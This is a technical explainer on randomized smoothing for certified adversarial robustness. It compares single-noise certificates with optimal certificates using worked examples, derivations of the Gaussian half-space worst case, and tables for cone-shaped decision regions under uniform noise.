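# Single-noise certificates and the optimal certificate in randomized smoothing: how much robustness goes unproved

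## Smoothed classifiers, their certificates and the gap between them

Randomized smoothing is a method for making a classifier provably resistant to small, deliberate changes in its input. If a neural network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker can usually find an adversarial perturbation, a change too small for a person to notice that makes the network return a different label. Researchers have proposed many training methods against these perturbations, but stronger attacks later broke most of them. Some researchers therefore look for certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation up to a given size can change the prediction.

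Size here means the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the change across all input coordinates. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a perturbation of norm 1.0 could change one pixel by 255, the full range from black to white, or a thousand pixels by 8 each.

Randomized smoothing starts from a base classifier h, which can be any function that assigns one class to each input. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to the input x and returns the class that h gives most often. The noise distribution q0 is called the smoothing noise, and the vote share p is the probability that h returns the winning class under it. The noise is usually Gaussian with standard deviation σ, added independently to every coordinate. If x shifts slightly, the old and new distributions of noisy inputs mostly overlap, so the vote share cannot change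 much.

Suppose the input is a single number and the base classifier h returns class 0 between 1 and 2, and class 1 everywhere else. At x = 0 it returns class 1, and an attacker can change the answer by adding slightly more than 1. Now add Gaussian noise with σ = 1. A noisy copy of x lands between 1 and 2 with probability 0.136, so the probability of class 1 is p = 0.864. The attacker's best move is to shift x to 1.5, where the probability of landing in that interval is still only 0.383. Class 1 therefore has probability at least 0.617 at every input, and no perturbation changes the smoothed prediction. Knowing only that p = 0.864, however, one can prove robustness only up to a finite radius.

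### Two certificates and two radii

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) gives definitions that make this comparison exact. It considers two classes, 0 and 1, and an input x for which the smoothed classifier returns 1. The vote share of class 1 at x is p(x, h, q0). An ε-certificate is any number that this vote share cannot fall below after an attack of norm at most ε. The certificate is successful if it exceeds one half, because class 1 then still wins. Zero is always a valid certificate, but it proves nothing about robustness.

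The optimal certificate is the best possible such number:

inf over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of p(x + δ, h, q0).

Ettedgui and colleagues use the term "perfect certificate" for the vote share after the worst attack on the actual classifier. Computing it requires knowing which class h returns at each point around x, and nobody has a practical way to find that out for a large neural network.

The single-noise certificate uses only the number p. It ranges over every classifier g that has the same vote share as h at x, and takes the lowest vote share that any of them could have after an attack:

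inf over all g with p(x, g, q0) = p(x, h, q0), and over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of p(x + δ, g, q0).

The g that attains this minimum is the worst-case classifier. Since h is itself a candidate, the single-noise certificate cannot exceed the optimal one. The underestimation ν is the optimal certificate minus the single-noise certificate. The definition in Ettedgui and colleagues also allows a list of noise distributions, and g must match h under each. The extra distributions, called probing noises, rule out candidates without changing any prediction.

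Both certificates can only fall as ε grows. The certified radius is the largest attack size for which the single-noise certificate stays above one half, and the true radius is the largest for which the smoothed classifier's own vote share does. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) instead call the true radius the "certified radius" and treat the provable figure as a lower bound on it.

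For Gaussian noise, Cohen and colleagues proved that the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A vote share of 0.9 gives 1.28σ, and 0.99 gives 2.33σ. They also proved that the guarantee is tight, meaning that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone. In the one-number example above, the formula gives 1.10, while the true radius is infinite. The certificate is smaller because it must hold for every classifier with p = 0.864, including a classifier other than h that an attack just beyond 1.10 defeats.

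ν can be a poor measure of how much radius goes unproved. Suppose the noise is uniform between −1 and 1, the input is x = 0, and h returns class 1 between −10 and 10 and class 0 outside. The vote share is 1, which shows only that h returns class 1 between −1 and 1, so the worst-case classifier returns class 0 everywhere else. The single-noise certificate is therefore 1 − ε/2, which reaches zero at ε = 2. This gives a certified radius of 1, although the true radius is 10.

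| Attack size ε | Single-noise certificate | Optimal certificate | ν | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | both succeed |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | only the optimal certificate succeeds |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | both fail |

At ε = 0.5, a sizeable ν does not change the certification outcome. At ε = 12, ν is zero, yet the certified radius is a tenth of the true one. Even a tiny ν can change the outcome if it separates 0.51 from 0.49.

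The height of a certificate above one half still has some practical value, because in practice the smoothed classifier predicts from a finite number of noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who pushes the vote share to just over one half can make their prediction procedure abstain at a high rate, even inside the true radius.

### Missing information and the runner-up's share

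A published radius can be smaller than hoped for four reasons: missing information about h, a shortcut in handling the runner-up class, sampling loss, and the limits of the smoothed classifier. Only missing information produces ν. More noisy copies do not supply that information, because even infinitely many would only make p exact, leaving the same candidates that share it. Raising σ gathers information from a wider area, but Ettedgui and colleagues observe that it also lowers accuracy, since the standard method uses the same noise to make predictions and collect evidence.

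Cohen and colleagues give the full Gaussian radius as (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p is the top class's share of the votes and p_B is the runner-up's. Their certification procedure takes a shortcut by replacing p_B with 1 − p, as if all the remaining votes went to one other class. This matters only with three or more classes, and it changes little when p is close to 1. When p is below one half, the shortcut gives no certificate, even where the full formula does. With shares of 0.45 and 0.20, for example, the full formula gives a radius of 0.36σ.

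Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much certified radius the shortcut loses on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. With σ = 1, the average certified radius was 0.50 with the shortcut and 0.61 with a separate bound on the runner-up. Voráček divides the permitted error probability between two bounds, one for the winner and one for the second most frequent class in the sample, arguing that this class has at least as many votes as the real runner-up. Delattre and colleagues reject that division, giving a counterexample and arguing that the error probability has to cover every class. Their method groups the rare classes, which leaves three to five bounds to control on ImageNet instead of a thousand. The dispute probably does not change the size of the loss much, since certified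 accuracy in the experiments of Cohen and colleagues was not very sensitive to the permitted error probability.

### Sampling loss

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues run h on n noisy copies, count the votes for the winning class, and replace p with a lower confidence bound. Their defaults are n = 100,000 and a permitted error probability of α = 0.001, so the radius is valid with 99.9% confidence over the random draw of the noise. They usually use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the lowest p for which a count at least as high as the observed one has probability greater than α.

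The certified radius is largest when all n copies agree. If the true share is p, this happens with probability pⁿ, so the lower bound on p is α^(1/n). With the default settings, α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, the bound is about 0.99993 and the certified radius is about 3.8σ. The procedure certifies only this radius even for a classifier that always returns the same class, whose true radius is infinite. With the same α, raising the cap to 4σ takes about 220,000 copies, and raising it to 5σ takes about 24 million.

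The effect is large enough to change which of two models looks better. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, compare a constant classifier, which is right on half of a balanced two-class dataset, with a classifier that has p = 0.9 on every input. With σ = 1, the constant classifier has the higher average radius with 50 copies (0.565 against 0.544), the lower with 100 (0.750 against 0.756), and the higher again with 200 (0.913 against 0.909).

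Away from the cap, sampling loss is modest with the standard 100,000 copies. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that finite sampling multiplies the average radius by about 1 − 1.64z/√n, where n is the number of copies and z is 3.29 for α = 0.001. The loss is under 2% at 100,000 copies and about 54% at 100. This approximation assumes that most vote shares lie above 0.7 but not very close to 1, where the cap applies. In a test on LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images, with a second model judging each answer harmful or harmless, 100 copies gave about half the radius that 10,000 did.

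Processing the standard number of samples is slow, however. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time, and most work on sampling since 2024 aims to reduce this computation.

One approach is to use better statistics while keeping a separate guarantee for each input. Voráček showed that the Clopper–Pearson bound is more conservative than its stated confidence requires, especially near p = 1, and gave a randomized version that is optimal among confidence intervals for this problem. The improvement at the cap is usually small. When all 100,000 copies agree, a median draw raises the radius from 3.81σ to about 3.84σ. He gained more by using confidence sequences, which update the bound as copies arrive and stay valid whenever the user stops. Deciding whether a CIFAR-10 image was robust at a preset radius took about 500 to 2,200 copies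 on average, compared with 2,000 to 4,600 for an earlier adaptive method.

Other work gives up some of that guarantee for speed. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) trains a second network to predict the vote counts, which avoids drawing noisy copies at test time, but Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, point out that it lacks formal guarantees. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, add a guarantee by measuring how far such a network overestimates p on held-out inputs and subtracting an allowance. Certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of sampling, with one network evaluation instead of up to 10,000. This guarantee holds with high probability over inputs drawn from the same distribution as the held-out ones, but an input that an attacker has already altered may not come from that distribution.

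*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) handles altered inputs by requiring only that the originals come from the calibration distribution. Its test bounds how often, on average over inputs, it accepts a prediction that an attack has flipped. On ImageNet, at radius 0.14 and with a 5% limit on such errors, the test accepted 56% of inputs, while ordinary smoothing certified 70%. The certification step needed one evaluation instead of 1,950, although choosing the label still took 50.

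Lin and colleagues still sample, but from an approximate distribution over class probabilities, which they derive by approximating the network as linear near x. This reduces computation by nearly an order of magnitude. The confidence bound covers the vote share of the approximate distribution, so it applies to h only to the extent that the approximation is accurate, although they present the resulting certificates as formally valid.

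All these methods estimate or bound the same single number. If one of them delivered p exactly and for free, ν would be unchanged.

### Limits of the smoothed classifier itself

Smoothing changes a classifier's predictions and can make them less accurate. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues were 67% accurate at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. Some classes lose more accuracy than others. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) prove that a bounded decision region shrinks once σ is large enough, because more of the noise around its points falls outside it. On CIFAR-10, with base classifiers trained on noisy images, they found that raising σ from 0.12 to 1 lowered accuracy from 93% to 73% on the best class and from 68% to 21% on the worst.

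The average certified radius among correctly classified images kept rising with σ, from 0.34 at σ = 0.12 to 1.80 at σ = 3. The average over all images, with errors counted as zero, peaked at 0.51 around σ = 0.5 and then fell to 0.32.

No certificate can undo this, including the optimal one, which is optimal only for one smoothed classifier, with h and q0 fixed. Changing the noise or how the base classifier is trained gives another smoothed classifier, whose optimal certificate may be higher. The optimal certificate also doesn't describe the base classifier. In the one-number example, h returns class 0 at x = 1.5, but the smoothed classifier returns class 1 there with 0.617 of the vote. If class 0 is the right answer, smoothing has removed the whole region where h was correct, and the infinite true radius at that point only means that no attacker can change the smoothed classifier's wrong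 answer.

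## A flat decision boundary: no gap

If the two classes of a base classifier meet along a flat boundary, the single-noise certificate for Gaussian smoothing loses no robustness to missing information. The reason lies in the worst-case classifier behind that certificate. Infinitely many classifiers have the same vote share p, but finding the worst one only requires choosing where to place a total probability of p.

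### The worst case as a budget problem

Suppose a single attack δ moves the centre of the noise from an input x to x + δ. A noisy copy can land in any of five cells, with the following probabilities before and after the attack.

| Cell | Probability at x | Probability at x + δ | Ratio, after to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.39 | 2.6 |
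| E | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4 |

Let p = 0.9, so that class 0 has 10% of the noise at x. The worst-case classifier puts that 10% where the attack increases probability the most. It first assigns all of cell E to class 0, and the attack quadruples E's probability from 0.05 to 0.20. The remaining 0.05 covers a third of cell D and grows to 0.13. Class 0 then has 0.33 and class 1 has 0.67, the lowest share class 1 could have after this attack under any classifier with p = 0.9. With p = 0.8, class 0 would fill both D and E, and class 1 would lose the vote with 0.41.

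The ranking must use the ratio, not the difference. Cell D gains more probability than E (0.24 against 0.15), but spending the whole budget on D would give class 0 only 0.26. *The Shadow Price of Power* (2009), a teaching note on hypothesis testing, explains this in economic terms, with a point's probability under the first distribution as the cost of including it and its probability under the second as the benefit. One adds points until the benefit per unit of cost falls to a threshold, which acts as a price. In the example the price is 2.6, the ratio of the last cell used, so raising p from 0.90 to 0.91 would raise the certificate by 0.026.

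The actual classifier may be very different from this. If h returns class 0 on a third of cell A and nowhere else, p is still 0.9, but the attack shrinks class 0's share of the vote from 0.10 to 0.02. Class 1 then has 0.98 of the vote, but one can prove from p only that it has at least 0.67.

Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) turned this procedure into a general algorithm in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*. It groups all possible noisy inputs by ratio, sorts the groups, and assigns class 1 to them in order, starting with those that lose the most probability, until the total reaches p. Only the total within each group matters, so the algorithm also works when a group contains infinitely many points.

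The last group usually has to be split, as cell D was. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the discrete case as a fractional knapsack problem, in which the last item packed can be cut. If a cell is a single sentence, a deterministic classifier cannot return class 0 on a third of it. The calculation therefore also includes classifiers that answer at random. Including them can lower the bound but cannot make it invalid.

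### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

With continuous noise, the cells shrink to points and densities replace probabilities. Let r(z) be the density at z of the noise centred on x + δ, divided by that of the noise centred on x. Let S be the set of points with r(z) ≤ t, where t is chosen so that S holds a share p of the noise centred on x. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the classifier that returns class 1 exactly on S has the smallest possible vote share at x + δ among classifiers with vote share p at x, so it is the worst case for δ.

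The proof is a swap argument. Compared with S, any other classifier g with the same p excludes some points inside S and adds points outside S, and these two sets have equal probability at x. The attack multiplies the probability of the excluded set by at most t and that of the added set by more than t. So g's probability after the attack is at least as high as that of S.

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, proved the lemma for a statistician who must decide which of two distributions produced the data. The statistician wants the highest detection rate for a fixed false-alarm rate. In smoothing, the two distributions are the noise around x and the noise around x + δ. The false-alarm rate corresponds to 1 − p and the detection rate to the share of class 0 after the attack, so the test with the highest detection rate gives the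 worst-case classifier.

Other papers set up the same problem differently. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) starts from the opposing class and defines a growth function, the largest probability that a region of known initial probability can reach when the noise shifts. Class 1 is safe as long as a region that starts with probability 1 − p cannot grow to one half. Zargarbashi and colleagues write the search as a linear program with infinitely many unknowns, one for the classifier's answer at each possible input. The lemma reduces these unknowns to one threshold, t, and a generalised version for several noise distributions reduces them to one constant per distribution.

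### Gaussian noise makes the worst case a half-space

Let ε be the length of δ, and let u be the position of a point z along the direction of δ, measured from x. Both Gaussian densities have the same constant in front, so their ratio depends only on the squared distances from z to the two centres. The parts of those distances at right angles to δ are equal and cancel, which leaves

r(z) = exp((εu − ε²/2) / σ²).

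The ratio r(z) increases with u and depends on no other coordinate, so r(z) ≤ t exactly when u ≤ c for some number c. S is therefore a half-space with a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack. Neyman and Pearson's first example, a test of whether the mean of a normal population had shifted, has the same geometry. The boundary of its best region is perpendicular to the line along which all the observations are equal.

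It remains to find c. At x, the coordinate u is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so the half-space has probability Φ(c/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Setting this equal to p gives c = σΦ⁻¹(p). After the attack the mean of u is ε, and class 1 keeps

Φ((c − ε)/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ).

This value falls as ε grows and is the same for every direction of attack, so it is the single-noise certificate for all attacks of size up to ε. It exceeds one half when ε is below σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius.

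Suppose σ = 1, p = 0.9 and ε = 1. The boundary of the worst-case classifier lies 1.28 from x, and the region beyond it holds 10% of the noise. The attack moves the centre of the noise to within 0.28 of the boundary, so that region now holds about 39% and the certified share of class 1 is about 61%. An attack of size 1.28 puts the centre on the boundary and ties the vote. At ε = 2, class 0 would have 76%. The calculation doesn't involve the dimension d, so these numbers are the same for an input with one coordinate and for an ImageNet photograph.

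With a separate figure for the runner-up class, the worst case consists of two half-spaces with parallel boundaries. The attack moves away from the top class's half-space and toward the runner-up's, and the other classes fill the strip between them. For the earlier shares of 0.45 and 0.20, the boundaries are at u = −0.13σ and u = 0.84σ. An attack of 0.36σ, the radius from the full formula, lowers the top class's share and raises the runner-up's until both are about 0.31.

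### When the base classifier is linear

A linear base classifier has a flat boundary: it returns class 1 where wᵀz + b is positive and class 0 elsewhere, for a fixed vector w and number b. Suppose x is on the class 1 side, at distance D from the boundary. Gaussian noise around any point puts more than half of its probability on that point's own side, so smoothing changes none of the predictions and the true radius is D. The vote share at x is Φ(D/σ), so the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(Φ(D/σ)), is also D. Cohen and colleagues prove both facts.

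The two certificates agree at every attack size ε, so ν is always zero. The worst attack on a linear classifier moves the input straight towards the boundary and leaves class 1 with probability Φ((D − ε)/σ), which equals the single-noise certificate.

The noise level cancels as well. With D = 1.28, the vote share p is 0.995 at σ = 0.5, 0.90 at σ = 1 and 0.74 at σ = 2, and the certified radius is 1.28 each time. This assumes p is known exactly. If p were estimated by sampling, the cap of 3.8σ would limit the radius to about 0.95 at σ = 0.25.

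We can thus read σΦ⁻¹(p) as an apparent distance, which is how far away a flat boundary would have to be to produce the vote share p. Cohen and colleagues mention a later, more general result, which implies that moving the input by ε lowers the apparent distance by at most ε. An attack that moves the input straight toward a flat boundary lowers the apparent distance at this maximum rate all the way to the boundary.

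No other shape has this property. *Cheeger's isoperimetric problem for Gaussian mixtures* (Liehr, 2026) states the underlying inequality for shifts of a Gaussian distribution, with equality only if the region is a half-space perpendicular to the shift, apart from differences of zero probability. So with two classes and p strictly between 0 and 1, a base classifier with any other decision region has a positive ν at every attack size above zero, and its true radius is larger than the certified one.

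The gap can still be negligible. In the previous section's one-number example, with x = 0 and σ = 1, class 0 occupied the stripe between 1 and 2. As that stripe widens, its near edge becomes more like a flat boundary with no second edge behind it.

| Class 0 region | Vote share p | Certified radius | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.864 | 1.10 | infinite |
| 1 to 3 | 0.843 | 1.006 | 1.067 |
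| 1 to 4 | 0.841 | 1.000 | 1.003 |
| everything above 1 | 0.841 | 1 | 1 |

The far edge hardly matters when it is at least three standard deviations behind the near one, because almost no noise gets past it even when the attack reaches the near edge. Between the first two rows, p changes by only two percentage points while the true radius goes from infinite to 1.067, so a single vote share is a poor guide to such differences.

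### What "tight" means

Cohen and colleagues prove that their radius, σΦ⁻¹(p), is tight, meaning that p alone cannot support a larger one. For any longer attack, there is a base classifier with vote share p at x whose smoothed prediction the attack changes. One example is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the attack. The theorem does not establish whether the attack also changes the smoothed prediction of h.

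Tightness in this sense was still an advance, because two earlier analyses of Gaussian smoothing had derived smaller radii from the same information. Every smoothed classifier was therefore more robust than those analyses could prove, even when its base classifier was linear.

The theorem also rules out certifying any larger set of attacks that contains the ball, because the worst-case classifier can be a different half-space for each attack direction. An actual classifier does not change with the direction of the attack. If its boundary is flat, attacks of any length parallel to the boundary or away from it do no harm. The certified radius of a linear classifier is exact, but the certified ball contains only a small part of the attacks that the classifier withstands.

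Lee and colleagues state that tightness depends on which classifiers are considered. Their certificates are tight with respect to all measurable classifiers, which in practice means every classifier anyone could build. They then get larger certificates by considering only decision trees.

For neural networks, which are not linear, the gap between true and certified robustness may be substantial. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) cites Cohen and colleagues as observing that true robustness often exceeds the certified bound by a factor of two or more. They estimated true robustness by running attacks, which can miss perturbations that change the prediction, so such comparisons may overstate the gap.

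### Regions with no noise and regions with little noise

The information that p leaves out depends on the smoothing noise. For uniform noise, Lee and colleagues divide the input space into four regions, according to whether the noise covers them only before the attack, only after it, both before and after, or neither. The region covered only after the attack has probability zero at x. Assigning class 0 there does not change p, so the worst-case classifier returns class 0 throughout that region. Ettedgui and colleagues describe the certificate as "blind to everything outside that support", where the support is the region the noise can reach.

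Under uniform noise, even a flat boundary can leave a gap. In the earlier example with noise between −1 and 1 around x = 0, if h instead returns class 0 only above 1.28, the vote share and certified radius are both still 1, while the true radius is 1.28. If the boundary is at 0.5, within reach of the noise, p falls to 0.75. The certified vote share after a shift of ε is p − ε/2, so the certified radius is 0.5, equal to the true radius. Lee and colleagues find that in any dimension, with noise uniform between −γ and γ on each coordinate, the certified radius in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) can never exceed γ, even if h always returns the same class.

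Gaussian noise has no such limit, because it reaches every part of the input space. If the vote share were exactly 1, h would return the same class almost everywhere, and the formula would give an infinite radius. But distant regions hold very little of the noise around x and a great deal of it after a large attack. For an attack of size 3σ, the region more than 3σ from x in the direction of the attack holds 0.135% of the noise before the attack (about 135 of 100,000 noisy copies of x) and half of it afterwards.

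That is enough to notice if h returns class 0 in that region. But p combines those votes with the class 0 votes from everywhere else, so the certificate must hold even if they all came from the direction of the attack. Suppose h instead returns class 0 at points more than 3.2σ from x in either direction along some line. The vote share and the certified radius of 3σ stay the same, but the true radius is 3.2σ. The noisy copies show which side each class 0 vote fell on, but the single-noise certificate doesn't use that information.

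## A constant classifier and a narrow cone under uniform noise

Ettedgui and colleagues compute ν for a family of simple classifiers under uniform noise and find that it can come close to its maximum of 1. A noisy copy of x is uniformly distributed over a d-dimensional ball of radius r around x. Class 0 fills a cone with its tip at x, and class 1 fills the rest of the space. The half-angle θ is the angle between the cone's axis and its surface. At θ = 0 the cone has no volume, so h is in effect a constant classifier that always returns class 1. At θ = 90° the cone is a half-space with x on its boundary.

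For attacks of size ε ≤ r, one can prove that ν is largest for the constant classifier, falls continuously as the cone widens, and reaches zero slightly before 90°.

### Two balls and two crescents

An attack moves the center of the noise ball from x to x + δ. The old and new balls overlap, and each has a crescent outside the overlap. The two crescents have equal volume, and κ is the fraction of a ball's volume in each.

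The density ratio from the previous section is now zero in the crescent left behind, 1 in the overlap, and infinite in the newly covered crescent. The worst-case classifier again returns class 0 throughout the newly covered crescent, which doesn't change the vote before the attack. Its class 0 votes before the attack, a share of 1 − p, all lie in the overlap, so they still count after the attack. It must therefore return class 1 throughout the crescent left behind.

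The single-noise certificate is therefore p − κ, or zero if κ is larger than p. For example, it is 0.7 when p = 0.9 and κ = 0.2. Yang and colleagues derive the same rule for noise that is uniform on a set of any shape.

The actual classifier can do better than p − κ in two ways. It may return class 1 in part of the newly covered crescent, or class 0 in part of the crescent left behind. Under the worst attack, these two parts' shares of the ball add up to ν.

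Ettedgui and colleagues use reflections to show that the worst attack of size ε on a cone goes straight down the axis. A sideways component in the attack brings some new parts of the cone into the ball and drops others. Reflecting the new parts across the plane midway between the ball's old and new centres moves them closer to the axis, so they stay inside the cone and land among the dropped parts. The ball therefore loses at least as much of the cone as it gains. A similar reflection shows that moving farther along the axis always helps the attacker, since the cone gets wider in that direction.

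For the cones in the theorem, the crescent left behind contains no class 0. So ν is the part of the newly covered crescent outside the cone, and it shrinks as the cone widens.

### The constant classifier

When θ = 0, the whole newly covered crescent is class 1, so ν = κ. The optimal certificate is 1, and the single-noise certificate is the overlap, 1 − κ.

The overlap consists of two equal caps, each cut from a ball by a plane at distance ε/2 from its centre. Its share of the ball is the probability that a noisy copy lands more than ε/2 from x along the line of the attack, in either direction. This gives

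ν = 1 − I_{1−(ε/2r)²}((d+1)/2, 1/2),

where I is the regularized incomplete beta function, the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. In one dimension the formula reduces to ε/2r, which matches the earlier example with noise between −1 and 1. For any fixed ratio ε/r, the overlap shrinks to zero as d grows, roughly like (1 − (ε/2r)²) raised to the power d/2, and ν tends to 1. The certificate then proves almost nothing about a classifier that no attack can change.

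This happens because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. With d = 3,072, half of the volume is within 0.00023r of the surface. An attack of 0.01r typically changes a noisy copy's distance from the centre of the ball by only about 0.0002r, because the noise is almost perpendicular to the attack. But this change is about as large as the typical copy's depth below the surface, so many copies end up outside the new ball. An attack of 0.05r increases the distance by about 0.00125r on average, and most copies end up outside.

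For large d, the position of a noisy copy along any one line is close to Gaussian with standard deviation r/√(d+2), so the overlap is approximately 2(1 − Φ(ε√(d+2)/(2r))). The constant classifier's certified radius is the attack size at which the overlap falls to one half, about 1.35r/√(d+2).

| Dataset | d | ν at ε = 0.01r | ν at ε = 0.05r | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.048r |
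| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.024r |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.0035r |

The last column is a limit for every classifier, since no vote share can exceed 1. The constant classifier's true radius is infinite in every row.

The table holds r fixed, so the noise on each pixel gets weaker as the number of pixels grows. The standard deviation per coordinate is r/√(d+2), so the limit is always about 1.35 of these standard deviations. If r instead grows with √d, keeping the noise per pixel constant, ν no longer tends to 1. An attack of one standard deviation then gives ν = 0.38 in any high dimension. Yang and colleagues compare noise distributions on this per-coordinate scale, and Cohen and colleagues argue that higher-resolution images can tolerate even more noise per pixel. Ettedgui and colleagues attribute the poor results of smoothing in high dimensions to the growth of ν,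 an explanation that depends on keeping r fixed.

For some other noise shapes, the limit shrinks with dimension even relative to the per-coordinate standard deviation. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) applies the same overlap argument to noise that is uniform on a cube, with each coordinate between −b and b. An attack of size ε that changes every coordinate equally leaves an overlap of about exp(−ε√d/(2b)), so the constant classifier's certified radius is at most about 1.39b/√d. For CIFAR-10 that is 0.025b, or 0.04 times the per-coordinate standard deviation.

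### Cones between the extremes

When d is large, the true radius for a cone is approximately r/tan θ. The noise has length close to r and is nearly perpendicular to the axis, so an attack along the axis has to reach the point where the cone extends about r from the axis. The next table uses this estimate and the normal approximation for d = 3,072.

| Half-angle θ | Vote share p | Certified radius | True radius | ν at ε = 0.01r |
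|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (constant) | 1 | 0.024r | infinite | 0.22 |
| 45° | almost 1 | 0.024r | 1.0r | 0.22 |
| 85° | almost 1 | 0.024r | 0.087r | 0.22 |
| 88° | 0.973 | 0.023r | 0.035r | 0.16 |
| 89° | 0.833 | 0.016r | 0.017r | 0.05 |
| 89.71° | 0.609 | 0.005r | 0.005r | 0 |

In this many dimensions, even a nearly flat cone with a half-angle of 85° contains less than a millionth of the ball. Ettedgui and colleagues also estimated ν by simulation, with 200,000 samples for each angle and dimension, and found that it becomes large for almost every angle in high dimensions. This matches the table, where ν barely changes between 0° and 85°.

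They conclude that single-noise certificates are blind to the local curvature of the decision boundary. The first three rows support this. The vote shares agree to six decimal places, and so do the certificates, while the true radius runs from infinite down to 0.087r. (If one already knows that the region is a cone, two probing noises are enough to identify θ.)

The lower rows need a different explanation. A flat boundary at distance 0.035r from x gives the same vote share as the 88° cone, 0.973, and so the same certified radius, 0.023r. Its true radius is also the same, 0.035r. The shortfall is therefore the same without any curvature, so it must come from the uniform noise and its free crescent. In the theorem, narrowing the cone both sharpens the boundary and removes class 0 votes, and the loss of votes probably accounts for much of the rise in ν at wide angles.

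### Where the certificate is exact

The underestimation reaches zero at θ_m = arccos(ε/2r). At this angle, the cone's surface passes through the rim where the surfaces of the two balls cross. The newly covered crescent lies entirely inside the cone, and the crescent left behind lies entirely outside it. The worst-case classifier labels the two crescents the same way, so p − κ is the actual vote share after the attack.

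That vote share is always below one half. By the normal approximation, p at this angle is about Φ(ε√d/2r), while κ is about 2Φ(ε√d/2r) − 1. Subtracting gives a certificate of roughly 1 − p. For d = 3,072:

- With ε = 0.01r, θ_m is 89.71°. The vote share falls from 0.61 to 0.39.
- With ε = 0.05r, θ_m is 88.57°. The vote share falls from 0.92 to 0.08.

In both cases the attack is about twice as long as the true radius, so within this family the certificate becomes exact only for an attack that succeeds. Here ν = 0 means only that both certificates correctly indicate a failure, so it is not a favorable result for the certificate.

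Widening the cone further produces a small gap again. A half-space with x on its boundary has ν of about 0.008 for ε = 0.01r, because part of class 0 now lies in the crescent left behind. The previous section's exact result for flat boundaries does not apply here because it relied on Gaussian noise.

Ettedgui and colleagues state that their theorem also holds for a wedge, the region between two flat boundaries that meet along an edge. The constant-classifier limit carries over, because a wedge with no angle also has no volume. In three or more dimensions, however, ν does not reach zero at θ_m. Their proof requires the crescent left behind to contain no class 0, as it does for the cone. But the wedge's edge runs through x to the surface of the ball, and near the ends of that edge some of the wedge lies in the crescent. The error is small in high dimensions. For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.01r, the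 remaining ν is again about 0.008.

### Real decision boundaries

When the cone's tip is at x, an arbitrarily small perturbation can change the base classifier's prediction. Correctly classified images are not usually this close to a decision boundary. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the nearest boundaries around 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images and found them some distance from the images.

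The placement of the tip does not exaggerate the gap. Sliding the cone away from x along its axis leaves less of it in the newly covered crescent, so ν increases. The true radius grows by about the distance moved, while the certified radius stays below 1.35r/√(d+2). Once the tip is more than r away, the noise cannot reach the cone and the certificate is the same as for the constant classifier.

The cone's shape is harder to defend. A cone's surface is straight along lines from its tip and curves the same way in all other directions, but at every boundary point that Paiton and colleagues measured, the boundary curved one way in some directions and the opposite way in others. They also found a large subspace of directions in which the boundary was only slightly farther from the image than at its nearest point. They found that adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images,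 made the boundaries flatter, but they did not test networks trained on uniform noise, the natural base classifiers here.

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports that boundaries near natural images are highly curved in a few directions and flat in the rest, which suggests a shape closer to the wedge than to the cone. The difference between the two shapes matters a great deal in high dimensions. A wedge with a half-angle of 45° contains a quarter of the ball in any dimension, so p is 0.75. For d = 3,072, its certified radius is 0.0115r and its true radius is 0.0139r, about a fifth larger. For a cone with the same half-angle, the true radius is about 40 times the certified one.

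So the enormous ratios for narrow cones are probably a poor guide to trained networks. The limit of 1.35r/√(d+2) applies to any network smoothed with this noise, whatever the shape of its boundary. It doesn't show how often a gap occurs in practice, which Ettedgui and colleagues investigate with a test on CIFAR-10 models.

### The same classifiers under Gaussian noise

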